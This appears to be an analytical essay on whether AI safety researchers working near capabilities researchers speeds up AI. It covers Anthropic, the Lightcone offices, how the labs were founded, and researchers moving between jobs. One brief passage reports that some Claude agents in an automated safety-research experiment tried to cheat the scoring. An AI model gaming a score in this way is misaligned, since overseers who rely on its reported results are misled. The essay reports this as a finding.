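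The most detailed criticism of Anthropic by a recent employee is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh, who worked on capabilities, says he joined in October 2024 to train models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He believes Anthropic chooses altruistic people, and that this is part of the problem. If employees think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and almost any safety measure that might slow it down starts to seem not worth the delay.

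Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He now thinks the company has greatly accelerated the AI race, both directly and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He credits it with accepting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

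He also says he did not see how motivated his reasoning was until he left, because intelligent and well-meaning colleagues shared his biases. If so, working inside a lab can change what safety researchers believe as well as what they know, which the meeting model leaves out. But the people he talked to after leaving may have influenced his beliefs in the same way, since he spent the next three months in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists.

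Amodei's November essay answers Zarkesh's main charge, though it is not a reply to Zarkesh. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed by the company's filing for investors, which he reads in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as playing down the company's willingness to pay for safety and making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan.

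Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is well placed to influence the industry if its staff question their distrust of competitors and support a shared limit on the pace of development. He does not ask his former colleagues to resign. His advice is quite different from Bengio's, although both think people inside the labs underestimate the harm they do.

### When AI does the research

The value of inside access also depends on who can use the best AI research tools. Employees get new models first, and Anthropic's pause on general releases extends the period when only they and selected partners can use them. The pause may protect the public, but it puts outside safety researchers further behind.

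Both fields can use these tools, but the forecast that AI will speed up capabilities research before safety research is based partly on the clearer measures of success in capabilities research. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster, for example, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a future system would stay loyal to its developers once it became powerful enough to ignore them.

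In the earlier example, 15 years of safety work remain and dangerous systems are 10 years away. The order matters because, at the present pace, safety researchers will have done two thirds of that work when those systems arrive.

| Speed of capabilities research | Speed of safety research | Years until dangerous systems | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 | 67% |
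| 5 times faster | 5 times faster | 2 | 67% |
| 5 times faster | Twice as fast | 2 | 27% |

In the second row, automation does no harm as long as everything else needed for safety speeds up too. In the third row, safety researchers work twice as fast as they do now but finish much less. Inside access would have to raise their speed from twice to five times the present rate to make up the difference.

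Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up safety research. In July 2025, Anthropic let an AI agent attempt the hidden-objective exercise that its human teams had done. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

A more striking result followed in April 2026, from Anthropic researchers studying how a strong model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models a training method closed. Two people closed 23% of it in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for another five days and closed 97%.

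But the agents' best method brought no clear improvement when the researchers used it to train a full-sized Claude model, and some agents tried to cheat the scoring. The problem also had a clear numerical score, so it was the kind of safety research that, according to the forecast, AI will do well. The experiment doesn't show that AI can choose the right problems or judge arguments that can't be tested.

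Capabilities research already gets plenty of help from AI. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in the July week, twice the share for safety. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can do safety work too. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that labs must slow down to let risk prevention catch up.

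In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that nobody is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even accounting for the labs' "nebulous" plans to automate safety research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

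In late November 2026, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) quotes the full commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wording does not bar safety researchers from using the model immediately.

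Safety researchers probably gain only a small advantage from getting new models first. Suppose a lab trains a new model every 60 days, and each one lets researchers work 20% faster than the last. If safety researchers get each model immediately but capabilities researchers have to use the old one for the first 14 days, capabilities researchers lose about 4% of their output over the 60 days.

Lifland's group modelled this and estimated that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In the meeting model's example, contact between the fields made dangerous systems arrive about two weeks sooner, which a delay of this size would roughly cancel.

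Amodei also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would cause delays of about two months and of three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a wide range, and the group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The group expects Anthropic's six-week delay to its next large training run to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

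Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that people gain only 84 days even if six more model generations come before disaster and no progress happens during the waits. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Lifland is more favourable, partly because a lab gains practice from the experiment in a method that a law could later extend.

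Co-location could weaken the rule. Anthropic has to decide whether a project is "aimed at" improving capabilities, which can be hard, as RLHF shows. A safety team could use the new model on day one to find a better way of scoring answers, and engineers nearby could apply its results without using the model themselves. The rule would work best if Anthropic also recorded which safety results reached capabilities teams during the 14 days and let its outside evaluators check the record.

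### The White House accord

The largest American AI companies have promised to keep some safety oversight in-house. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei writes that it also encouraged other companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded outside evaluators.

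The accord makes it harder to separate safety research from capabilities research, because each company needs people inside it to run internal controls. If many safety researchers followed Bengio's advice, the signatories would still need staff for this work, and the replacements might worry less about the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". A company could keep its promise with a small group that checks compliance and does no research. Such a group would pass few ideas to capabilities teams, but it would also get few of the benefits of inside access.

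## Shared safety offices and the founding of AI companies

Many safety researchers outside the labs share offices. The best documented example is the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, because the organisers published their reasons for closing them. One was a fear that the offices were helping to speed up AI. Another was the much larger charge that people worried about AI had helped to start the leading labs.

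### The Lightcone Offices

The offices opened in August 2021 for people trying to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. Many users belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. About 100 people had more or less permanent access. The organisers estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties.

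FAR.AI and two smaller organisations, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main offices there. Trainees from SERI MATS, a programme for new safety researchers, worked there too. The organisers invited people whose work on extinction risk they admired, and people in good standing among effective altruists. They did not set out to attract engineers from the labs. The case is therefore better evidence about gathering safety researchers near the labs than about mixing the two fields in one building.

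The offices cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time. Including about $75,000 a year for the organisers' own time, the total was about $1.4 million a year.

### Why the organisers closed them

In January 2023, Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told users that the offices would close. The last day was 24 March. Habryka had built the offices on the assumption that the people working there were broadly on course to solve the world's most important problems. He now thought their work was likely enough to be doing harm that he could not justify helping it grow.

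Faster AI progress was a large part of the harm he had in mind. In a list of worries from October 2022, he wrote that talk about alignment had mostly made people excited about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keen to build it first. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought people who feared AGI had done a very substantial share of the work towards it. He also found much alignment research suspiciously hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and suspected that researchers used both labels because each brought them credit with a different audience.

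The date of that list shows that Habryka already feared his community was speeding up AI before FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and the collapse gave Habryka a separate worry about honesty. He thought the fraud came from habits that were common in the movement, such as using good intentions to excuse deception. The collapse also made him less willing to trust Anthropic, since he felt only slightly better able to judge the character of its leaders than that of FTX's.

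FTX's charitable fund supplied $4 million of the $9.5 million that Lightcone received in grants in 2022. But Pace said that cost had little to do with the closure and that he expected another funder, Open Philanthropy, to keep paying. He was more concerned about his team's time, because they were also renovating a hotel and he thought each site needed at least a fifth of his week.

Pace's other complaints were about culture. He thought too many newcomers wanted a well-paid job among pleasant people, and one user told him it was hard to tell whether they were curious about research or about how to get rewarded for it. Habryka added that several researchers felt they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work had improved.

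Pace also noticed that few new projects came out of the offices, except between people who already had a long history. This is only one organiser's impression, and a conversation can be useful without leading to a joint project. But if he was right, sharing a building led to less exchange of ideas than the organisers had hoped, whether those ideas would have helped safety or capabilities.

### What the users gained

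One SERI MATS trainee who spent a summer there estimated that talking to many alignment researchers made him learn more than three times faster than he would have in a place where he knew nobody else in the field. His training programme would probably have helped him in any office. Still, a large gain is believable for someone in his position, because a newcomer with nobody to ask can waste months on a problem that a colleague could explain in an afternoon.

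Gains for experienced researchers were probably smaller. A critic of the spending guessed that 30 full-time users would each have been a third less productive elsewhere, which would mean the offices added ten extra person-months of work each month. Given what the offices actually cost, each extra person-month would have cost about $11,600. The critic claimed they could support new researchers in Europe for about a third of that. Pace doubted it, because in his experience most people who receive free money and a broad goal produce little of value.

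These benefits came from contact between safety researchers, which the meeting model leaves out. An office that speeds up safety researchers without bringing in anyone from a lab is close to the best case for safety, as long as its users and their ideas don't later help capabilities research.

Another commenter went through Habryka's list and repeatedly asked the organisers what the offices had to do with it. The commenter asked how office space in Berkeley would lead to another AI company when people there generally thought that bringing powerful AI closer was bad. They also argued that some projects within the movement could do good even if the movement as a whole did harm.

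Pace answered by describing how a clever, charming person with terrible ethics could gain a good reputation in the movement, meet talented people at the office and persuade them to work on something that seems good but turns out to be corrupt. He thought that if the offices had existed when Bankman-Fried was starting out, the organisers would have let him in. The same could happen with an AI company. But neither Pace nor Habryka named a company, discovery or hire that the offices had contributed to capabilities research, so the commenter's objection stands.

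Closing the offices may not have changed much either. One commenter understood that, within weeks, the resident organisations had found money from the same group of funders for a new office.

### Lighthaven and other workspaces

For its next venue, Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, lent about $16.5 million for the purchase. The hotel became Lighthaven after $7–8 million of renovations. *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* advertised bedrooms, meeting rooms for up to 60 people and gardens for more than 200, and predicted that the number of people working there would grow.

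Someone later asked why the team had built a more expensive version of the offices it regretted. Habryka replied that Lighthaven charges for most of what it offers, so people have less reason to flatter the hosts. It mostly holds events and programmes, and only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, a number he expected to grow very slowly. He said he felt good about supporting all of them, and that the events brought in people from neighbouring communities. Pace added that the team had come to regret investing in that particular community, but had never decided that meeting in person was unimportant.

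This answers the worries about status and culture better than the worry about faster AI. A fee doesn't stop a visitor from taking an idea back to a lab, and a more open guest list probably means more meetings between safety and capabilities researchers. One of Lightcone's critics was angry that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a speaker.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and FAR.AI, in the same city, run similar shared workspaces, as does the London Initiative for Safe AI, which rents desks to safety groups and trainees. None of them is known to have measured how much its members learn from lab staff, or lab staff from them. They could start with little effort by keeping a register of joint projects and members' later jobs.

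### How worry about AI helped to start three labs

Habryka claimed more broadly that alignment ideas and the communities around them had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence for this differs from lab to lab.

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's three founders, met as researchers at University College London. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) reports that Legg was an early reader of LessWrong, a forum where people discussed the dangers of AI, and that he had given talks about those dangers. In 2010 the two went to a conference in San Francisco run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major backer.

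Few investors would have paid for AGI research in 2010, so DeepMind was probably founded earlier because of the introduction. But Hassabis already wanted to build AGI, and he might have found the money a year or two later. The image-recognition result that led most of the field to take up neural networks came from the University of Toronto in 2012, and DeepMind did not contribute to it.

A founder's belief in AGI doesn't guarantee useful progress towards it either. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, says Legg had recently set up a safety team and a secretive AGI team, which some colleagues called the "danger team". The AGI team spent time on a huge simulated world in which AI agents would learn by hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think the project led to anything. DeepMind as a whole largely ignored OpenAI's first two GPT models.

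DeepMind may have affected the pace of AI most by alarming other people. Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. OpenAI launched that December with both men as co-chairs. The email, made public through Musk's lawsuit, is direct evidence that safety arguments were part of the planning.

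In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been crucial in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but it fits the other evidence.

The safety community also funded OpenAI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years. A critic of the grant pointed out that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, a quarter of its expenses. Its total spending was therefore about $32 million, and a yearly instalment of $10 million would have covered almost a third.

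Of the three companies, Anthropic has the clearest link to people worried about AI, and without them it would not exist in anything like its present form. *Artificially incautious* recounts that its founders left OpenAI because they were uneasy about its approach to safety. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried led the next one in 2022.

In each case the founders or investors had met in person or worked together. They mostly exchanged beliefs, trust and money, which an economist would miss by counting only shared inventions.

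### What might have happened without them

The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that the race to build ever larger models could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo rejects this because computing was getting cheaper, so other companies would eventually have tried the same thing. Google, which developed the transformer, is the obvious candidate. One defender of the labs argued that if the three companies had not existed, the leaders would have been Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives would have cared less about the risks.

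A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* thought AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. Their reasoning was that customers don't want a system they can't understand, so companies would have had to do some of the same research anyway. This is plausible for safeguards in products, but less convincing for the early bets on AGI, which had no customers for years.

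The main uncertainty about Anthropic is whether it replaced another AI company or added one more. Its founders were already building large models at OpenAI, so leaving partly moved their work from one employer to another. henryaj notes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Anthropic had Claude in a private preview before ChatGPT came out, and Ngo credits the company for not releasing it first. But a second strong lab also creates competition. The forum user Pause AI / Veganish argued that Anthropic may be enlarging the industry by attracting investment, raising salaries and publishing a standard that lets AI models use other software. If most AI companies are growing while losing money, a new company can enter without displacing an existing one.

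Supporters reply that a worse company would have taken Anthropic's place. In the comments on Ngo's earlier essay, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one reader argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have been at the frontier, and that it would probably support a pause. Ngo objects that Amodei's race to build larger models at OpenAI helped create the problem that Anthropic was then supposed to solve.

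The cases also depend on each other. Altman and Musk would have had less reason to fear Google without DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company. Estimating a separate speed-up for each lab and adding the three together would therefore count some of the same months more than once.

### The argument that someone else would do it

In his email, Altman argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people may as well build it. People at all three labs have used this argument. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo, quotes his name for this habit, "jumping down the slippery slope". People treat an outcome as so certain that their own contribution hardly counts, and then become a main cause of it.

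A related argument is about overhang, a stock of unused resources that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities. If chips keep improving while software stands still, a later discovery could put all the spare computing power to use at once and cause a dangerous jump. Some people concluded that faster progress now was safer because it would leave less spare computing power for later.

The argument can work if one resource really is fixed. But Ngo shows that people worried about AI found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, until almost nothing was left to limit progress. He remembers Altman saying that faster progress would reduce the surplus of chips, but stopped believing him after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

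Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and his account describes his own mistakes. It still depends a good deal on memory and on his reading of other people's motives. He withdrew one claim about Amodei after receiving new evidence. He also corrects the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who named Christiano among those who favoured scaling up GPT-2, because Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported it.

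### Guesses of years gained

The news that the offices were closing led several people to guess how far the safety community had brought AGI forward. One person had understood Habryka to believe that it was more than a decade. Habryka said that an average of a decade seemed extreme, and gave about a 3% chance that people close to the community had brought AGI forward by more than ten years. He reasoned that chips would have become cheap enough within a decade for someone else to try the methods that labs were already using. Another commenter, who was very angry about what had happened, put the expected speed-up (the probability-weighted average) at around five years.

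Nobody published a calculation to support these opinions. They don't contradict each other, since a speed-up that averages five years may have only a small chance of exceeding ten. These estimates are far larger than Habryka's guess for ChatGPT, which was 16 weeks at most. Even if founding the labs had only a tenth of the five-year effect, the speed-up would be about six months.

It is harder to say whether safety gained enough in return, because the people who helped start the labs also helped create the field of safety research. Without them, AGI might be several years further away, but there might be hardly any safety researchers to use the time. Proportional gain is not a useful measure here, because a field that starts near zero can grow a thousandfold and still be far too small. A commenter on Ngo's earlier essay made a similar point by asking what the ratio of safety to capabilities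 progress would have been if nobody had publicly worked on alignment.

Another commenter there attributed the disappointing ratio to capabilities being easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak. Warning people that AGI was important was also bound to make some of them race towards it. If that is right, the community may not have had a much better option. But it could have warned people without giving a new lab almost a third of its yearly budget.

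### Whether this channel has weakened

A newer argument is that most of this history is right but won't repeat itself. In the 2010s few machine learning researchers took AGI seriously, so the safety community made up a large share of those who did and had a large influence on the first labs. Now almost everyone in AI has heard the case for taking AGI seriously, so one more person who becomes worried about AI and goes to work on it should speed up capabilities much less than before.

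An introduction to one investor could hardly matter as much now as it did in 2010, because more companies are pursuing AGI and money is no longer scarce. A contributor to *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* was fairly confident that no major organisation outside those three labs had a serious plan for AGI, and thought the whole idea might fade if they closed. Since then, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China have all built large models with AGI in mind. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, covers a 2026 statement on pacing AI whose signatories include staff at Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

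But people from the safety world have kept starting companies. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence. Ngo finds it hard to imagine a coherent strategy behind the company. In 2025, three people left Epoch AI, which had relied on donors worried about AI, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Situational Awareness, an investment fund started by a former member of OpenAI's alignment team, has put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production, according to Ngo. None of these is likely to matter as much as the founding of OpenAI, but the fund shows that belief in AGI can now speed up AI through the stock market as well as through research.

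A more serious reply is based on a distinction between people who work out for themselves where AI is going and people who talk about AGI because it has become respectable. On this view, most researchers at the labs still don't take rapidly self-improving AI seriously, but Anthropic's staff did, and this helped the company catch up with rivals from far behind.

Anthropic's rise fits this explanation, but the company also had skilled founders from OpenAI and a lot of money. The argument that the channel has weakened is probably right about founding and funding new labs, where the safety community now adds little to what commercial investors would do anyway. The argument is much weaker for research directions inside the labs, because one person who correctly guesses the next step can still get thousands of others to work on it.

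## What researchers carry when they change jobs

Few researchers ever start a company, but many change employers, and co-location makes this easier. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) cites AnnaLee Saxenian's finding that staff turnover at Silicon Valley electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year in the 1970s and reached 59% at small firms.

When an engineer leaves one lab's capabilities team for another's, the new employer may avoid months of experiments that the engineer already knows will fail. This speeds up capabilities research and leaves safety researchers less time, even though the size of each field stays the same. A safety researcher who moves between labs can save the new employer's safety team time in the same way.

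As in the meeting model, when a researcher moves from safety to capabilities, safety loses a much larger share of its staff than capabilities gains. The researcher also brings some of safety's ideas to the larger field. Someone who moves in the other direction may bring experience with large training runs.

Researchers who leave a lab for an independent organisation such as METR usually stay in safety research, so the number of people working on safety and on capabilities doesn't change. They know how a lab makes decisions and where problems tend to go unnoticed. But they lose access to unreleased models, and their knowledge of the lab's methods goes out of date.

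### How much knowledge follows a recruit

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced citations of important semiconductor patents and found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. According to Singh and Agrawal's summary of the study, this happened more where engineers often moved between local firms. This supports the suspicion that job moves explain some of the local citations in studies of cities. But Silicon Valley differs from other regions in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference job moves explain.

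*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. New employers were more likely to use knowledge from the engineer's old firm when they were less tied to their own earlier work, when the engineer's expertise was far from theirs, and when the engineer worked outside their main technologies. Moves abroad passed on knowledge about as well as moves within a country.

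On this evidence, a capabilities team might learn more from a safety researcher than from another capabilities engineer. Yet Jin and colleagues found that inventors from other fields added almost nothing to their coworkers' output. Both results could be right if a firm uses outsiders' ideas mainly in the work those outsiders do themselves.

Singh and Agrawal measured how much of a hiring firm's use of a recruit's earlier inventions comes from the recruit. They started with 3,976 patents, filed between 1981 and 1990, whose inventors later joined another firm. They matched each one with a patent of the same age and technology class by an inventor who didn't move. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent.

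| Yearly citations by the hiring firm, per patent | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit's patent | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Matched patent | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

Even before the move, the hiring firm cited the recruit's patents nearly three times as often as the matched patents, since firms try to hire people whose work they can use. Singh and Agrawal therefore looked at how much the gap grew. They estimated that hiring the inventor added 0.0283 citations a year, a small number because it counts one firm's citations of one patent. The increase was 202% of the rate before the move, so the firm's use of the recruit's earlier ideas roughly tripled.

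The patents were public the whole time, so the firm could have used the ideas without hiring anyone. But the increase in citations doesn't mean that its existing staff learned much. In a more closely matched sample of 2,543 pairs, about 46% of the extra citations came from the recruits' own later patents, 22% from people who had shared a patent with them, and only 32% from other colleagues. For at least eight years after the move, recruits accounted for more than a third of the firm's citations of their earlier work.

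If AI labs are similar, a capabilities team that hires a safety researcher gets much of the benefit from that person's own work, and loses that benefit if they leave. But software could spread the benefit more widely. When a recruit improves the program a lab uses to train its models, every colleague who runs it benefits without having to learn how it works, and this doesn't show up in citations.

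The job moves in this study were not random. A firm may hire an expert and start using the expert's ideas because it is entering a new field, and it might have used those ideas without the hire. Singh and Agrawal therefore prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas.

Some workplaces also learn more from recruits than others. *Learning by hiring*, a study of 94 American chemical engineering departments, found that recruits most helped the research of colleagues who had also joined recently. Departments gained more if their members often worked together and had similar expertise. Recruits may help Anthropic in the same way, since at its average growth rate since 2022, most of its researchers and engineers would have joined within the past year. But employees may be reluctant to change when a recruit suggests another way of working if their company's methods fit together closely,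 according to research by Pham and colleagues described in Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*.

### Moves between AI labs

Zeki's data on AI companies' technical staff show which labs are gaining people. Nolan reports these ratios of arrivals to departures:

| Company | Period | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
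| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

Anthropic was well placed to learn from other employers' former staff, while few of its own staff left and could teach its rivals. The ratio of arrivals to departures probably exaggerates this advantage. Any fast-growing company hires many people, and some of them are new graduates who know no rival's secrets.

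Most of Google DeepMind's recent leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Some colleagues left together or soon after one another. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold's second version, 13 have now left Google DeepMind. A group that already works well together can probably put its old methods to use faster than a single recruit.

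Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left Google DeepMind over the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki calls this a net loss, but the lab was still hiring more people than it lost. At two arrivals per departure, about 31 specialists would have joined for every 19 who left.

These figures don't separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers. Zeki selects people by job title, such as research scientist or machine-learning engineer, and both fields use those titles. If safety researchers changed jobs as often as everyone else, they would make up only about three or four of every 100 leavers. They could be leaving at twice the normal rate without visibly changing the totals.

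Zeki also excludes managers, so it may miss the head of a safety team. Transfers within a company don't count as arrivals or departures either. If Anthropic moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, as Zarkesh says it did, the ratios would not reflect those transfers.

The figures therefore mostly reflect knowledge passing from one capabilities team to another. This would happen without safety researchers nearby, so it isn't an argument against co-location. But it weakens the protection that secrecy offers in the meeting model, because a safety idea that helps one lab's engineers can reach a second lab as soon as one of those engineers is legally and contractually free to work there.

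### Safety researchers who moved

Individual cases give some idea of how safety researchers move, although the best-known involve unusually prominent people. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month to continue his work on how people can supervise very capable AI. OpenAI broke up the alignment team he had helped to lead. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. Moves like these can concentrate the safety field in one company without shrinking it.

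Researchers who change jobs can also spread a line of research. Neel Nanda recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Chris Olah mentored him at Anthropic, where he found that interpretability suited him. He learned the subject there and now works at a rival, Google DeepMind.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He stayed about six months, then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a new company that builds AI models. Lilian Weng, who had led safety systems at OpenAI, was one of its founders. Both could use their knowledge of how to make models safer to make better products, and a headcount would probably include both as losses to safety. But Thinking Machines also promised to contribute to safety research, so their job titles don't show how much of their effort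 the field lost.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and Benton joined METR from Anthropic's safety team in 2026. Someone who has worked inside a lab knows which internal tests to ask about and which reassuring answers to question further. If more staff follow Bengio's advice to leave, independent organisations could gain much of this knowledge, although former employees may not be free to share the details.

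A lab that loses a researcher may also learn from the new employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite another firm's patents after losing employees to it, and attributes this to social ties. By the same logic, engineers at Anthropic may pay more attention to METR's results now that a former colleague works there. That would help METR's warnings reach the people who build the models, but it could also bring useful safety ideas to capabilities teams sooner.

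### What trainees do after a safety programme

Training programmes can show where larger groups of safety researchers end up. The MATS fellowship (formerly SERI MATS) pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, some of them at frontier labs. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied.

Of the alumni who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals). Another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4%, worked on capabilities. Alumni on safety teams at the labs generally classed their work as alignment or control.

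The 1.4% leaves out two alumni who answered later. MATS lists how these two and the one it counts described their work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another combined alignment with pretraining there. Pretraining is the main training run, which gives a model most of its general abilities, so few jobs affect capabilities more directly. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which would count as safety work under most definitions.

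About 85 alumni didn't reply, and people who had left safety research may have been less likely to answer. If a tenth of the non-respondents had gone into capabilities, the true share would be about 6%. Someone at MATS has since given a higher figure in an online discussion, saying its longer-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities.

MATS now says it has trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If eight alumni work in those fields for every one who works on capabilities, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities. That would still be a small minority, but seven times the share in the first survey.

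### When a programme sends people to both fields

Another participant in that discussion used invented numbers to show that a programme could help safety even if half its graduates went into capabilities. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If a programme sends 500 people into each field, capabilities grows by 5% to 10,500 and safety by 50% to 1,500, so the ratio falls to 7:1.

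In the earlier example, 15 years of safety work remain and dangerous systems are 10 years away. If each field speeds up in proportion to its staff, the programme brings dangerous systems forward by nearly six months but lets safety researchers finish five years sooner. They would then finish about six months after dangerous systems arrive, instead of five years after.

The fall from 10:1 to 7:1 assumes that none of the 1,000 recruits would have joined either field without the programme. The result can be very different if some would have joined anyway.

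| What the recruits would have done without the programme | Ratio without it | Ratio with it |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 would have joined capabilities | 11:1 | 7:1 |
| None would have joined either field | 10:1 | 7:1 |
| The 500 safety recruits would have joined safety, and the others neither field | 6.7:1 | 7:1 |
| All 1,000 would have joined safety | 5:1 | 7:1 |

In the third row, the programme's only effect is to give capabilities research 500 more people. In the last row, it also takes those people away from safety. If all the capabilities recruits are new to the field, as in the third row, the programme improves the ratio unless more than about 86% of the safety recruits would have come anyway.

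This threshold is much stricter if lost time counts ten times as much, as in the forum estimate described earlier. The 5% gain in capabilities then cancels the 50% gain in safety, so the programme breaks even only if every recruit is new, and it does net harm if even a few of the safety recruits would have come without it.

The person from MATS guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, but thought ten was also reasonable. Based on staff counts alone, the number would be between 23 and 34. Guessing 100 means assuming either that the gap between the fields is larger or that safety researchers achieve more per person.

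### Whether the recruits would have come anyway

In 2023, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked 329 people, including lab employees, staff of safety organisations and promising newcomers, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funder's staff, reports that 60% named a programme or organisation it supported among their top four influences. University groups were the most common, at 25%. Only 2% named SERI MATS, but the survey mainly covered influences from 2020 to 2022, when the programme was new.

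80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this survey to support its view that the field would have grown much less without such programmes. 80,000 Hours has an interest in the answer, since 20% of respondents named it as an influence and Coefficient Giving funds it. Coefficient Giving also found some of the respondents through the programmes it was trying to assess, and knowing who had sent the survey may have affected their answers. Someone may also name a university group as an important influence on their career even though they would have entered the field without it.

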